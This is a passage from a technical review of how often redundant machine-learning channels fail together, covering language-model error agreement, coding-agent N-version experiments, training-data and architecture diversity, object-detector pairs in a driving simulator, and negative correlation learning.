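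*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

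More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. In a regression on the first leaderboard, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added more than 13. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the effect of accuracy. When the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer both count as wrong and agree with each other. Such questions make up a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve.

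Kim and colleagues calculated the 60% agreement rate only from questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how often models fail on the same questions. Two models that shared only one error in 14,042 questions would have a 100% agreement rate if they gave the same wrong answer to that question. The reliability of a 1-out-of-2 system depends on how many questions both models get wrong. Agreement on the wrong answer matters when a system votes or compares outputs, because two identical errors can outvote a correct third channel or pass a comparison without raising an alarm.

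*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (Ding, 2026) reports both quantities, but for only 46 graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 and chose the same wrong option on six. Given the models' accuracies, if their failures were independent, both models would have been wrong on about nine questions in the first pair and ten in the second. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the excess with Sonnet, but it could easily explain the one with Opus. Some of the questions also seem flawed. On one of these, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models tested chose the same option, which differed from the answer key.

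*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from different providers, but this figure needs even more careful interpretation. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the probability minus the outcome, so the correlation is not the ρ for yes/no failures. Even excellent forecasters will all give an unlikely event a low probability, and if it happens, they will all err in the same direction. This is also true of people, but Spiro cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so the models do seem unusually alike.

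The best evidence about failures on the same input comes from programs written by language models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and checked which tests each solution failed (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). In about two-thirds of pairs, the solutions failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than expected by chance, and the overlap was greater on tests of extreme inputs. A majority vote among three solutions achieved 43% of the improvement it would have achieved if they had failed independently, and 27% when the same model wrote all three.

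Nogueira and colleagues also found that the strongest models had the most distinctive failures, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. But the two groups measured different things. Strong models may fail on the same input less often and still choose the same wrong answer when they fail together. The tasks also differed, and only a few of the 12 models were strong.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with language models in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed all 200 acceptance tests. In a run of a million inputs, 27 versions never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently.

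Changing the programming language did not help much. Of the pairs of versions written in different languages in which both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a single mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a given circle, many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for one version to 131 for a majority of three. But the worst groups of three failed 419 times, because at least two of their members were wrong on the same inputs.

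### What separate teams still share

Spiro suggests that the models are alike because their developers train them on much of the same public internet text, adjust them with similar human feedback and use related architectures, but did not test which matters most. Kim and colleagues found that, on the leaderboard with 349 models, sharing a base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to agreement on errors, slightly more than sharing a developer.

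A buyer may not know what two products have in common. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Two teams that never meet can still build pedestrian detectors with the same weaknesses. If both train on the same public images and few of these show wheelchairs at night, both networks will probably struggle with such scenes. Starting from the same pretrained weights (the numbers set by an earlier round of training) can give both networks the same blind spots before either team begins its own training. Textbooks and published training recipes also lead engineers to similar choices. Knight and Leveson deliberately let their students in Virginia and California look up the same geometry, because they expected rival companies to use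 the same references too.

Shared labelling rules can also hide the errors they cause. Suppose annotators follow a rule not to mark people partly behind a parked car. Both networks learn to ignore such people, and if the test images are labelled under the same rule, both networks are scored as correct. Knight and Leveson recognised the equivalent problem in their experiment, where a fault shared by all 27 versions and the reference program would have gone unnoticed.

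In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) advise developers of self-driving vehicles not to assume that channels fail independently, and to base estimates of failure correlation on experiments where possible. They recommend deliberately varying the development tools, network architectures, training data and sensor manufacturers, and using a testing team independent of the developers. From experiments with conventional programs, they expected a diverse pair to fail 10 to 100 times less often than a single version. Ron and colleagues later measured only about a threefold gain for coding agents, although they used majority votes among three versions.

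The TIGARS team also found that diversity can change when developers retrain a network. In one experiment, additional training raised a cyberattack detection network's accuracy from 97.7% to 99% on 170,603 test cases. But the retrained network failed on 784 cases that it had previously got right, nearly half of its total errors. If another channel also fails on those cases, the update has created new joint failures. So developers need to measure the joint failure rate again after every update.

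## Does training channels on different data separate their errors?

Two networks trained on the same images can learn the same weaknesses, and training them on different images can help separate their errors. How well this works depends on how the datasets differ. Random samples from one collection change the errors only slightly, and the loss of accuracy can easily outweigh the gain. Datasets that differ in content can separate errors much further, but each network may then perform poorly on images the other handles well.

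### Four ways to vary the data

| Practice | What differs between the networks | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | Which images each network sees, and how often | The source, the labelling rules and about 63% of each network's distinct images |
| Disjoint random halves | Every individual image | The source and the labelling rules |
| Separately collected datasets | Places, seasons, cameras, annotators | Whatever the collectors have in common, such as a labelling standard |
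| Different processing of the same data | The look of the images, such as their colour or texture | The scenes and usually the labels |

To draw a bootstrap sample from 10,000 images, a developer picks one at random 10,000 times, returning it to the pool each time. Some images are picked more than once, and about 37% are never picked. Disjoint halves have no images in common, but they still share the collection's gaps and labelling rules. If a set of 100,000 street scenes contains ten images of wheelchairs at night, each half gets about five.

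In the Eckhardt and Lee model, two networks trained on separate random samples still come from one development process, so the same inputs remain hard for both. Separate samples only remove the shared errors that come from training both networks on the same unrepresentative sample. For instance, if a sample happens to contain very few red lorries, two networks trained on it may both miss them.

*Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles* (2025), a paper on statistical estimation with several networks, describes a trade-off between two ways to randomly sample the training data. Splitting the data into disjoint parts eliminates the correlation that comes from shared training data, while bootstrapping only reduces it but gives each network more data.

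### How much do separate random samples change?

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) compared training on separate data with other sources of variation. They trained ResNet-18 networks, a common 18-layer design, on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. Some pairs of networks shared no training images. Others learned from the same images but started from different random weights or saw the images in a different order.

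| What differed within the pair | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Order of the images | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

On CIFAR-100, channels trained on separate images disagreed about ten percentage points more than channels that differed only in their starting weights, with almost no change in error. But different starting weights alone had already produced most of the disagreement.

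What this means for joint failures depends on how often two wrong answers differ, and CIFAR-100 offers 99 wrong answers for every image. Let e be the average error rate, D the disagreement, J the joint failure rate and s the share of joint failures in which the two wrong answers differ. Exactly one network is right on 2(e − J) of the images, and both are wrong in different ways on sJ. Adding these gives D, so:

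J = (2e − D) / (2 − s)

Jiang and colleagues did not report s. On CIFAR-100, their averages are consistent with a joint failure rate of 36% to 67% for channels trained on separate images, and 38% to 68% for channels that differed only in their starting weights. These ranges overlap so much that training on separate images may not have reduced joint failures at all.

If s was the same in both conditions, whatever its value, separate images reduced joint failures by about 13% on CIFAR-100 and 11% on CIFAR-10. Separate images probably also made the networks' wrong answers differ more often, in which case the true reduction was smaller.

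### What the smaller training sets cost

All the networks in that comparison had the same number of training images. If a developer instead splits one fixed collection between two networks, each learns from half as much data. Suppose two networks trained on the whole collection each fail on 4% of inputs, with an error correlation ρ of 0.40. By the earlier formula, p² + ρp(1 − p), they fail together on 1.7% of inputs. The table shows how low the correlation would have to be to keep joint failures at 1.7% if splitting the data made each network less accurate.

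| Failure rate of each network after the split | Highest ρ that breaks even |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.30 |
| 6% | 0.24 |
| 8% | 0.14 |
| 13% | 0 |

Losing a single percentage point of accuracy already requires the correlation to fall by a quarter to keep the joint failure rate unchanged. At 13%, even independent errors would only break even. When errors are rare, the joint failure rate is close to ρp, where ρ is the correlation and p is each network's failure rate, so if p doubles, ρ must halve.

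If separate images cut joint failures by 11%, a rise of about 12% in each network's error rate is enough to cancel the gain. On CIFAR-10, the networks that Jiang and colleagues trained on 10,000 images were wrong about 34% of the time, while training on 2,000 images gave error rates of roughly 50% to 60%. That is roughly 18% to 28% more errors each time the data halves. A developer with 20,000 such images would therefore probably get fewer joint failures by training both networks on all of them rather than on separate halves.

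### Bootstrapped ensembles

Most people who build ensembles of deep networks have stopped resampling the training data. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which popularized deep ensembles, trained every member on the entire dataset because deep networks typically perform better with more data. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) warns that an ensemble trained on bootstrap samples can perform worse than a single network trained on all the data.

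*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) reports results for eight regression tasks. The bootstrapped ensemble had a larger typical error than the full-data ensemble on all eight, by 3% to 38%. The paper attributes this to each member effectively seeing less data.

Missing data may not be the whole explanation. *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* (Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran, 2020) adjusted for the share of distinct images in each sample and still found that bootstrapped ensembles did no better than simpler ones.

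*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) suggests another reason. Jain and Bates gave the training examples random weights instead of leaving some out, and trained several networks on each weighted dataset. This let them separate the variation in predictions caused by the data from the variation caused by random seeds, which control each network's starting weights and the order of training. Reweighting the data contributed 0.21 times as much variation as the seeds on CIFAR-10, 0.42 on news articles, 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.55 on photographs of skin lesions. Developers can get the larger share of this variation by changing the seed, without giving up any data.

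Bootstrapping also has theoretical support. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) analyses a linear model and finds that a bootstrapped ensemble with suitable settings can represent the remaining uncertainty exactly. Without bootstrapping, the ensemble can fall short by an amount that depends on the signal-to-noise ratio.

All these results concern averaged predictions or estimates of uncertainty. A 1-out-of-2 system could in principle gain from bootstrapping where an average does not, but it would have to overcome the same loss of accuracy.

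### Data from different sources

Unlike random samples of one collection, separately collected datasets can have different gaps. Jiang and colleagues showed how much this can matter in another experiment, using PACS, a set of photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained pairs of them on one style at a time.

Networks trained on photographs were wrong on 2.5% of photographs but 72% of sketches. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 25% of the sketches, so even if one network was right every time they disagreed, both were wrong on at least 59% of them. Both networks in each pair trained on the same photographs, so the experiment did not test splitting the data, but a random split would not have given either network any sketches.

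Networks trained on sketches were wrong on 4.4% of sketches and 52% of photographs. Two networks can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is, so if one network had been trained on sketches and the other on photographs, both would have been wrong on at most 4.4% of sketches and 2.5% of photographs.

That is a large improvement on two photograph networks, but the mixed pair is hardly redundant, because the system depends almost entirely on one network for sketches. If the developer can pool the data, two networks trained on both styles may well be safer, since each could cover for the other. The case for separate sources is stronger when each dataset is good enough for the whole task.

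Sometimes data can't be pooled because its owners cannot share it. For such cases, *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) found that any reasonable way of combining the owners' data or networks gave some protection when the inputs changed. Stitching, which connects layers of separately trained networks, worked better than a plain ensemble. However, stitching is unsuitable for a redundant safety system because the networks are no longer separate channels.

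Two networks adapted from the same foundation model (a large, general-purpose pretrained network) also share pretrained weights, and using separate datasets to adapt them doesn't address this. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) conclude in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* that a shared foundation model is one cause of correlated errors. However, for models adapted to different tasks, they define correlation in terms of average performance on separate test sets, which cannot show how often two channels fail together on the same input.

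### Different processing of the same images

Developers can also change what a network learns without collecting new data. Stylized-ImageNet consists of ImageNet photographs that an algorithm has repainted in the style of various paintings. The objects keep their shapes and labels but lose their original textures, so a network can no longer recognise an elephant by the texture of its skin.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, used error consistency (κ) to compare the effect of training data with that of architecture. They measured κ between a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and each of two other networks. One was a VGG-16, an older design, trained on the same photographs, and the other was a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

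| Test images | κ with a different architecture | κ with different training images |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Images in the style of paintings | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Outlines of edges | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Shape of one object with the texture of another | 0.59 | 0.27 |

On all five kinds of test image, changing the training images lowered κ more than changing the architecture did. The difference was small for silhouettes, but Geirhos and colleagues say they confirmed the general pattern with other networks. Their tentative explanation is that datasets contain shortcuts, features that happen to predict the right label, and that any sufficiently flexible network will find the same ones. Repainting the images removes some of these shortcuts.

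The lowest κ values may partly reflect a gap in accuracy, because κ, like ρ, is low when one network is much better than the other. If one were right on 90% of images and the other on 40%, κ could not exceed about 0.14. One network was trained on the repainted images of Stylized-ImageNet, so a gap of this kind could explain much of why κ was only 0.09 on images in the style of paintings.

Simpler processing of the training images can also affect which conditions a network handles well. Geirhos and colleagues found that three networks trained by a method called SimCLR were unusually accurate on noisy and low-contrast images. Ordinary networks did just as well when trained with the same random crops, flips, colour changes and blur, so the advantage came from the processing rather than the training method. Two channels trained with different processing might therefore have trouble in different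 conditions, although this experiment measured accuracy and not the overlap between errors.

### Training on faulty labels

Datasets also contain labelling mistakes, and splitting the data separates only some of them. *D-semble* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2025) cites published estimates that 33% of a Udacity driving dataset and 70% of a Lyft one have wrong or missing labels. Its own analysis of CIFAR-10 found that the most common confusion was between cats and dogs.

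Two random halves of CIFAR-10 would contain that confusion at about the same rate, so both networks could learn it. A wrong label caused by a random misclick would appear in only one half, but a developer may not need to split the data to deal with such errors. *United We Stand* (2023) found that ensembles whose members all train on the full dataset help much more when many labels are wrong, because overfitting is then worse.

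Chan and colleagues compared three ways of making ensembles resistant to faulty labels: different architectures, different subsets of the data, and copies of a network saved at different points in its training. None was consistently best. Their program searches for good combinations of the three, and the ensembles it found were on average 9% more resilient than those trained on bootstrap samples. They define resilience as keeping a high accuracy score despite the faults, so the figure does not measure how often the networks fail together.

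The same group did count joint failures in *ReMlX* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2025). They trained three architectures on the same set of German traffic signs, then repeated the training with 30% of the labels wrong.

| Networks that read the sign correctly | Original labels | 30% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 79% | 58% |
| Two | 15% | 24% |
| One | 3% | 12% |
| None | 1% | 4% |

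The networks' average error rate rose from roughly 8% to 20%. The share of signs on which a majority vote fails rose from about 4% to 16%, and the share that all three networks misread rose from 1% to 4%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misread at most about 0.1% of the signs before the change and 1% after it. Different architectures gave the networks only partial protection against faults in their shared labels. Chan and colleagues did not test whether separately labelled data would have protected them better.

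## Do different architectures make different errors?

A developer with only one dataset can still train two networks with different architectures on it. Their errors usually differ more than those of two networks with the same architecture, but the gain is modest. On ImageNet, pairing a standard network with a different architecture instead of a retrained copy removes about a tenth of the joint failures. Measurements from 2026 on other kinds of images found groups of inputs that every tested architecture gets wrong.

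### Convolution and attention

Many different rules would label the same training images correctly. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of those rules rather than others, and it depends partly on the architecture.

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. A filter is a grid of weights, often three pixels by three, that responds strongly to one local pattern, such as a vertical edge. The network uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner also detects it everywhere else. Each later layer filters the output of the layer before it, so information from distant parts of the image combines only gradually.

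A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, for example 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and exchanges information between them through attention. For each patch, it calculates how relevant every patch in the image is, then updates the patch's description with an average weighted by relevance. Even in the first layer, the description of a wheel patch can therefore include information from a handlebar patch on the far side of the image.

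Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) explain in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* that a convolutional network's local filters can encourage it to classify by texture instead of shape. It might miss a pedestrian whose coat resembles the wall behind, while a transformer might recognise the outline but have trouble with a person in an unusual setting. In Littlewood and Miller's model, the two architectures would then have different difficulty functions, and a mixed pair would share fewer failures.

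Different architectures may still make similar errors. Attention is flexible enough to imitate convolution, so a transformer may learn much the same filters as a convolutional network. Shortcuts in the data can also lead both architectures to make the same mistakes. Tuli and colleagues cite earlier work showing that local details alone are enough to classify most of ImageNet. If fur is enough to identify every cat in the training set, both architectures can learn to rely on it and will then fail on a hairless cat.

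### Evidence from image classification

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency (κ) between 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The test pictures included outlines, silhouettes, and objects with the texture of something else. On all three kinds, the networks' errors matched each other more closely than people's did. The highest κ was 0.79, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on outlines, although the two networks differ in depth (121 layers and 18) and in how their layers are connected. CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops modelled on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.71 with an ordinary ResNet-50.

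Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give a way to interpret these values. Suppose that two networks are equally accurate, and that one copies the other's success or failure on a share κ of the images and succeeds or fails independently on the rest. At κ = 0.79, when one network fails, the other also fails at least 79% of the time.

The exact figure of 0.79 is unreliable, because it is the highest of 120 pairs and comes from only 160 images. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for κ was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, and they recommend at least 1,000. But the finding of high consistency does not depend on that value, because it appeared across many pairs and several kinds of picture.

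All of those networks used convolution. To test attention-based networks, Tuli and colleagues compared four vision transformers and a ResNet with people, using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The transformers chose the shape more often than the ResNet and had a higher κ with people. However, the ResNet was closer to people in which categories it mistook for which others. The two architectures evidently do not make identical errors, but the study compared each network only with people, so its results cannot show how often a transformer and a ResNet fail on the same picture.

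Attention ought to help most when a network has to combine scattered details. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested this with objects drawn as separate dots or short line segments, and transformers did not show the expected advantage. Convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet images recognised 32.5% of the objects on average, and transformers trained on the same images recognised 31.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups could still have failed on different pictures.

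In 2021, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured how much the errors of different networks overlap. They paired a ResNet-50 with other models of similar accuracy on ImageNet and recorded each pair's error inconsistency, which is the share of images that exactly one of the two models gets right. The joint failure rates below are calculated from those figures and the models' published accuracies.

| Main difference from the ResNet-50 | Error inconsistency | Joint failure rate |
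|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 8.5% | 20% |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 8.5–11.3% | 19–20% |
| Architecture | 10.3–14.7% | 17–19% |
| Training objective | 12.5–12.8% | 18% |
| Dataset | 12.5–23.0% | 13–17% |

Error inconsistency generally grows as the training methods diverge, but joint failures fall much less. Changing the training settings raised error inconsistency by up to a third but barely affected joint failures, because the settings that changed the errors most also made the network less accurate. Across the 17 other architectures, the joint failure rate averaged just under 18%, which is about 9% fewer joint failures than with a retrained ResNet-50 but still about three times the 6% expected if failures were independent.

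The ImageNet-trained transformer ViT-B/16 had the highest error inconsistency in the architecture group, 14.7%. However, its joint failure rate with the ResNet-50 was slightly over 17%, while the rates for three versions of Inception-V3, an older convolutional design, were all slightly under 17%. The transformer's errors were more distinctive, but it also made more of them. Because the group included only one transformer, we cannot determine from this comparison how much the attention mechanism contributes.

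Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also looked at which images each network was more confident about. Networks trained on different datasets specialised in recognisable subjects, such as nature or man-made objects. The researchers found no such specialisation by class when only the architecture differed. This is a drawback for a safety argument, because a developer who cannot say which inputs the second channel will get right has to rely on measured failure rates alone.

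### Recent vision models

Architectures in 2026 are more varied, but they still share many errors. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, trained two convolutional networks, two vision transformers and two foundation models to sort brain scans into four classes. Each model misclassified between 4.4% and 5.5% of the test images, and all six misclassified the same 3.25%. About three-quarters of the most accurate model's errors were therefore on images that the other five also misclassified. Combining the models did not improve on the best one.

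Near-duplicate images cannot explain the overlap in errors among Asare's six models. More than a third of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set, which makes those images easy for every model and concentrates the errors on the rest. But even if every error fell among the other images, six independent models would almost never all fail on the same one. On scans from another source, the models' accuracies ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%, so architectures that seem interchangeable on one test can differ widely on another.

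*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compared ten models on classifying each pixel of a hyperspectral image, which records many wavelengths of light, in areas kept separate from the training data. Architecture clearly affected accuracy, as the gap between the best and worst models was 11 times the average variation between training runs. Yet in one run, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels.

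Many pixels were misclassified by exactly one model. The counts fell steadily up to six models, then rose again at nine and ten. Independent errors would not produce that second rise, which suggests that some inputs have a failure probability close to 1 for every architecture. Adding an eleventh would probably not help with those inputs. Almost all of them belonged to two of the classes, and all ten models misclassified 1,156 of these pixels in all five training runs. Errors also overlapped more among the four strongest models (0.54, where 1 would mean identical errors) than among all ten (0.47).

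Different architectures may sometimes make the same errors because of the images themselves. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that every model misclassified the same 823 images of skin lesions, when chance would have produced about three at most. The possible causes it lists include features of the images, shared training data and similar architectures. If an image lacks the information needed to classify it, changing the network cannot help.

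General-purpose models that answer questions about pictures show the same limits. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 of them from eight families, such as Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL. The correlation between two models' scores on each question averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Families differ in training data and methods as well as architecture, so architecture may not explain the whole gap. Bugaud calculates from the correlations that the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions, the most accurate model was right but the majority was wrong.

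Whether mixing architectures improves accuracy also depends on the task. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) reports that combining convolutional networks with transformers did not help on photographs of birds but helped substantially on facial expressions. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model* (2026) compared an ensemble of five networks of both types with a single foundation model, a tenth of the ensemble's size, that was pretrained on chest X-rays. The single model did better, and averaging its output with the ensemble's did not help, but it lost its advantage under the ensemble's training recipe. Neither comparison measured how often the networks failed on the same inputs.

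### Seven detectors in a simulated town

Nagao and Machida found larger differences between architectures in a driving experiment from October 2026. They recorded 2,000 images from a car's central camera in one town of the CARLA simulator, which supplies the correct box around each object. They ran seven object detectors on the images: three small versions of YOLO (v5n, v8n and v11n), SSD, RetinaNet, FCOS and RT-DETR, which uses attention. They evaluated all 21 pairs and all 35 groups of three.

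They scored the detectors with Cov_OD and Cer_OD, their object-level versions of Cov and Cer. Suppose an image shows three objects. Both detectors find the first, only one finds the second, and neither finds the third. Cov and Cer are then both zero, but Cov_OD is 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3.

Cov_OD is calculated from a pool of all the real objects in an image and all the false alarms from any detector. The share of this pool on which every detector is wrong, averaged over the images, is the object-level joint error, and Cov_OD is one minus that error. The same tables also give the average error of the two detectors in a pair, which is half the sum of the share on which at least one is wrong and the share on which both are wrong.

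| Pair | Joint error | Average error of the two detectors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 0.156 | 0.203 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 0.145 | 0.188 |
| SSD and YOLOv11n | 0.142 | 0.213 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 0.096 | 0.185 |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 0.087 | 0.169 |
| FCOS and YOLOv11n | 0.072 | 0.175 |
| FCOS and SSD | 0.071 | 0.196 |

The best mixed pairs have about half the joint error of the YOLO pairs. Nagao and Machida conclude that different architectures cover each other's errors better, but the full results only partly support this. SSD is not a version of YOLO, yet pairing it with a YOLO model gave a joint error of 0.142 to 0.158, no better than pairing two YOLO models. RetinaNet and FCOS are both built on a ResNet-50, yet together they had a low joint error.

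Each of the 15 best pairs includes RetinaNet, FCOS or RT-DETR. On their own, these three detectors scored between 0.53 and 0.59 in mean average precision (mAP), compared with 0.52 for YOLOv8n and 0.43 for SSD. mAP is a standard measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. Adding a more accurate detector tends to reduce joint errors whatever its design, because a pair's joint error rate can't exceed the error rate of its better member.

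Accuracy does not fully explain joint error, though. Pairing YOLOv8n with RT-DETR gives almost the same average error as pairing it with YOLOv11n, but a third less joint error.

The measure also has a weakness, because adding a useless detector can lower the joint error. If one detector misses two of ten objects, its error is 0.2. Adding a second detector that finds none of the objects and draws ten boxes on empty road doubles the pool to 20. The shared errors remain the two missed objects, so the joint error falls to 0.1. Similarly, two detectors can appear to complement each other because one tends to miss objects and the other tends to raise false alarms. Developers could produce that difference in a single network by changing its confidence threshold. For a car that brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian, the share of real pedestrians that both channels miss would be a more useful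 figure.

A third detector brought smaller gains. The three YOLO models had a joint error of 0.131, much worse than the pair of FCOS and SSD. The best group of three, which added RT-DETR to that pair, reached 0.054. Nagao and Machida advise choosing a third detector that has a low Cer_OD with both existing ones, meaning it is seldom right at the same time as they are. But in their own results, YOLOv5n has a lower Cer_OD than YOLOv11n with both FCOS and SSD, yet adding it to them reduces joint errors less. A detector can have a low Cer_OD because it is often wrong, so it is safer to measure the joint error of each group of three directly.

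Nagao and Machida acknowledge that they have not validated the results outside this dataset. All the images show a single simulated town, and images recorded moments apart probably contain many of the same objects. Even the ranking of the pairs might change on real roads.

### How much reaches the output

A low joint error does not guarantee a good output. To measure how much of the benefit remains after the outputs are combined, Nagao and Machida added detectors one at a time and merged their boxes with a consensus rule, which requires at least half of the detectors to report a box.

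| Detectors | Joint error | Votes needed | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.194 | 1 of 1 | 0.522 |
| + RT-DETR | 0.096 | 1 of 2 | 0.580 |
| + RetinaNet | 0.068 | 2 of 3 | 0.560 |
| + FCOS | 0.050 | 2 of 4 | 0.609 |
| + SSD | 0.044 | 3 of 5 | 0.559 |

Combining four detectors by voting raised mAP from 0.522 to 0.609, but RetinaNet alone scores 0.588, so most of that gain doesn't require voting. The joint error fell with each added detector, but mAP dropped twice, both times when the rule began to require an extra vote. The second drop also coincided with the addition of SSD, the weakest detector, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

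Accepting every box does not solve the problem, because FCOS and SSD, the pair with the lowest joint error, then score 0.551, less than FCOS alone.

Nagao and Machida also ran a single network, YOLOv8n, on images from a central camera and up to four others placed 30 or 60 cm to either side of it. With all five cameras, the joint error fell from 0.194 to 0.097, about the same as with two different detectors on one camera. But mAP under the consensus rule fell from 0.522 to 0.374.

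The position of the boxes explains much of this fall. Nagao and Machida scored every camera against the objects' positions in the central view, but a nearby car appears in a different place when the camera moves sideways. A correct detection by YOLOv8n can then count as both a miss and a false alarm, because its box overlaps too little with the one from the central view. The extra false alarms also enlarge the pool, which makes the joint error look smaller. Engineers would have to convert all the detections to common coordinates before they could measure what the additional cameras can contribute.

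## How does negative correlation learning work?

Negative correlation learning (NCL) trains the networks together, with a loss that rewards each one for departing from the group's average output. Different training data or architectures may also separate the networks' errors, but they do not make difference part of the training goal. The reward has a sound mathematical basis when a system averages its networks' outputs. In a 1-out-of-2 system, which does not average them, the same reward can favour the wrong pair of networks.

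### The ambiguity decomposition

NCL is simplest for networks that output a number. Suppose a pedestrian is 10 metres from a car, and two networks estimate the distance at 8 and 13 metres. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The average of their estimates is 10.5 metres, which has a squared error of 0.25. This is smaller because one estimate is too low and the other is too high, so their errors largely cancel.

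Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed exactly how much averaging gains. Call the target t, the output of network i fᵢ, and the average output f̄. Write fᵢ − t as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − t), square it, and average over the networks:

average of (fᵢ − t)² = average of (fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − t) × average of (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − t)²

The middle term is zero, because deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

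(f̄ − t)² = average of (fᵢ − t)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The last term is the ambiguity, the spread of the outputs around their average. In the example, both estimates are 2.5 metres from the average, so the ambiguity is 2.5² = 6.25, and the squared error of the average is 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25.

The ambiguity is never negative, so the squared error of the average output is never larger than the average squared error of the networks, though it can be larger than that of the best network. More ambiguity helps only if the average individual error grows by less than the ambiguity does. If the estimate of 13 metres became 15, the ambiguity would almost double, to 12.25, but the squared error of the average would rise from 0.25 to 2.25.

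Like disagreement between classifiers, ambiguity can be measured without knowing the right answers. The networks' average squared error is at least as large as the ambiguity, so high ambiguity means high average error. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose which new examples to label. In their experiment, five networks learned a simple function better from the most ambiguous examples than from random ones.

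### The loss and one training step

Liu and Yao (1999), in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, wanted networks that specialise and cooperate, and aimed for negatively correlated errors instead of merely uncorrelated ones. In their method, network i minimises this error:

eᵢ = ½(fᵢ − t)² + λpᵢ, where pᵢ = (fᵢ − f̄) × (sum of fⱼ − f̄ over all the other networks)

The first part is the ordinary squared error, and the second is a penalty scaled by λ. Since the networks' deviations from the average add up to zero, the other networks' deviations add up to −(fᵢ − f̄). The penalty therefore equals −(fᵢ − f̄)², so it rewards outputs that are far from the average.

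To train a network, a developer needs the derivative of its error with respect to its output:

derivative = (fᵢ − t) − λ(fᵢ − f̄)

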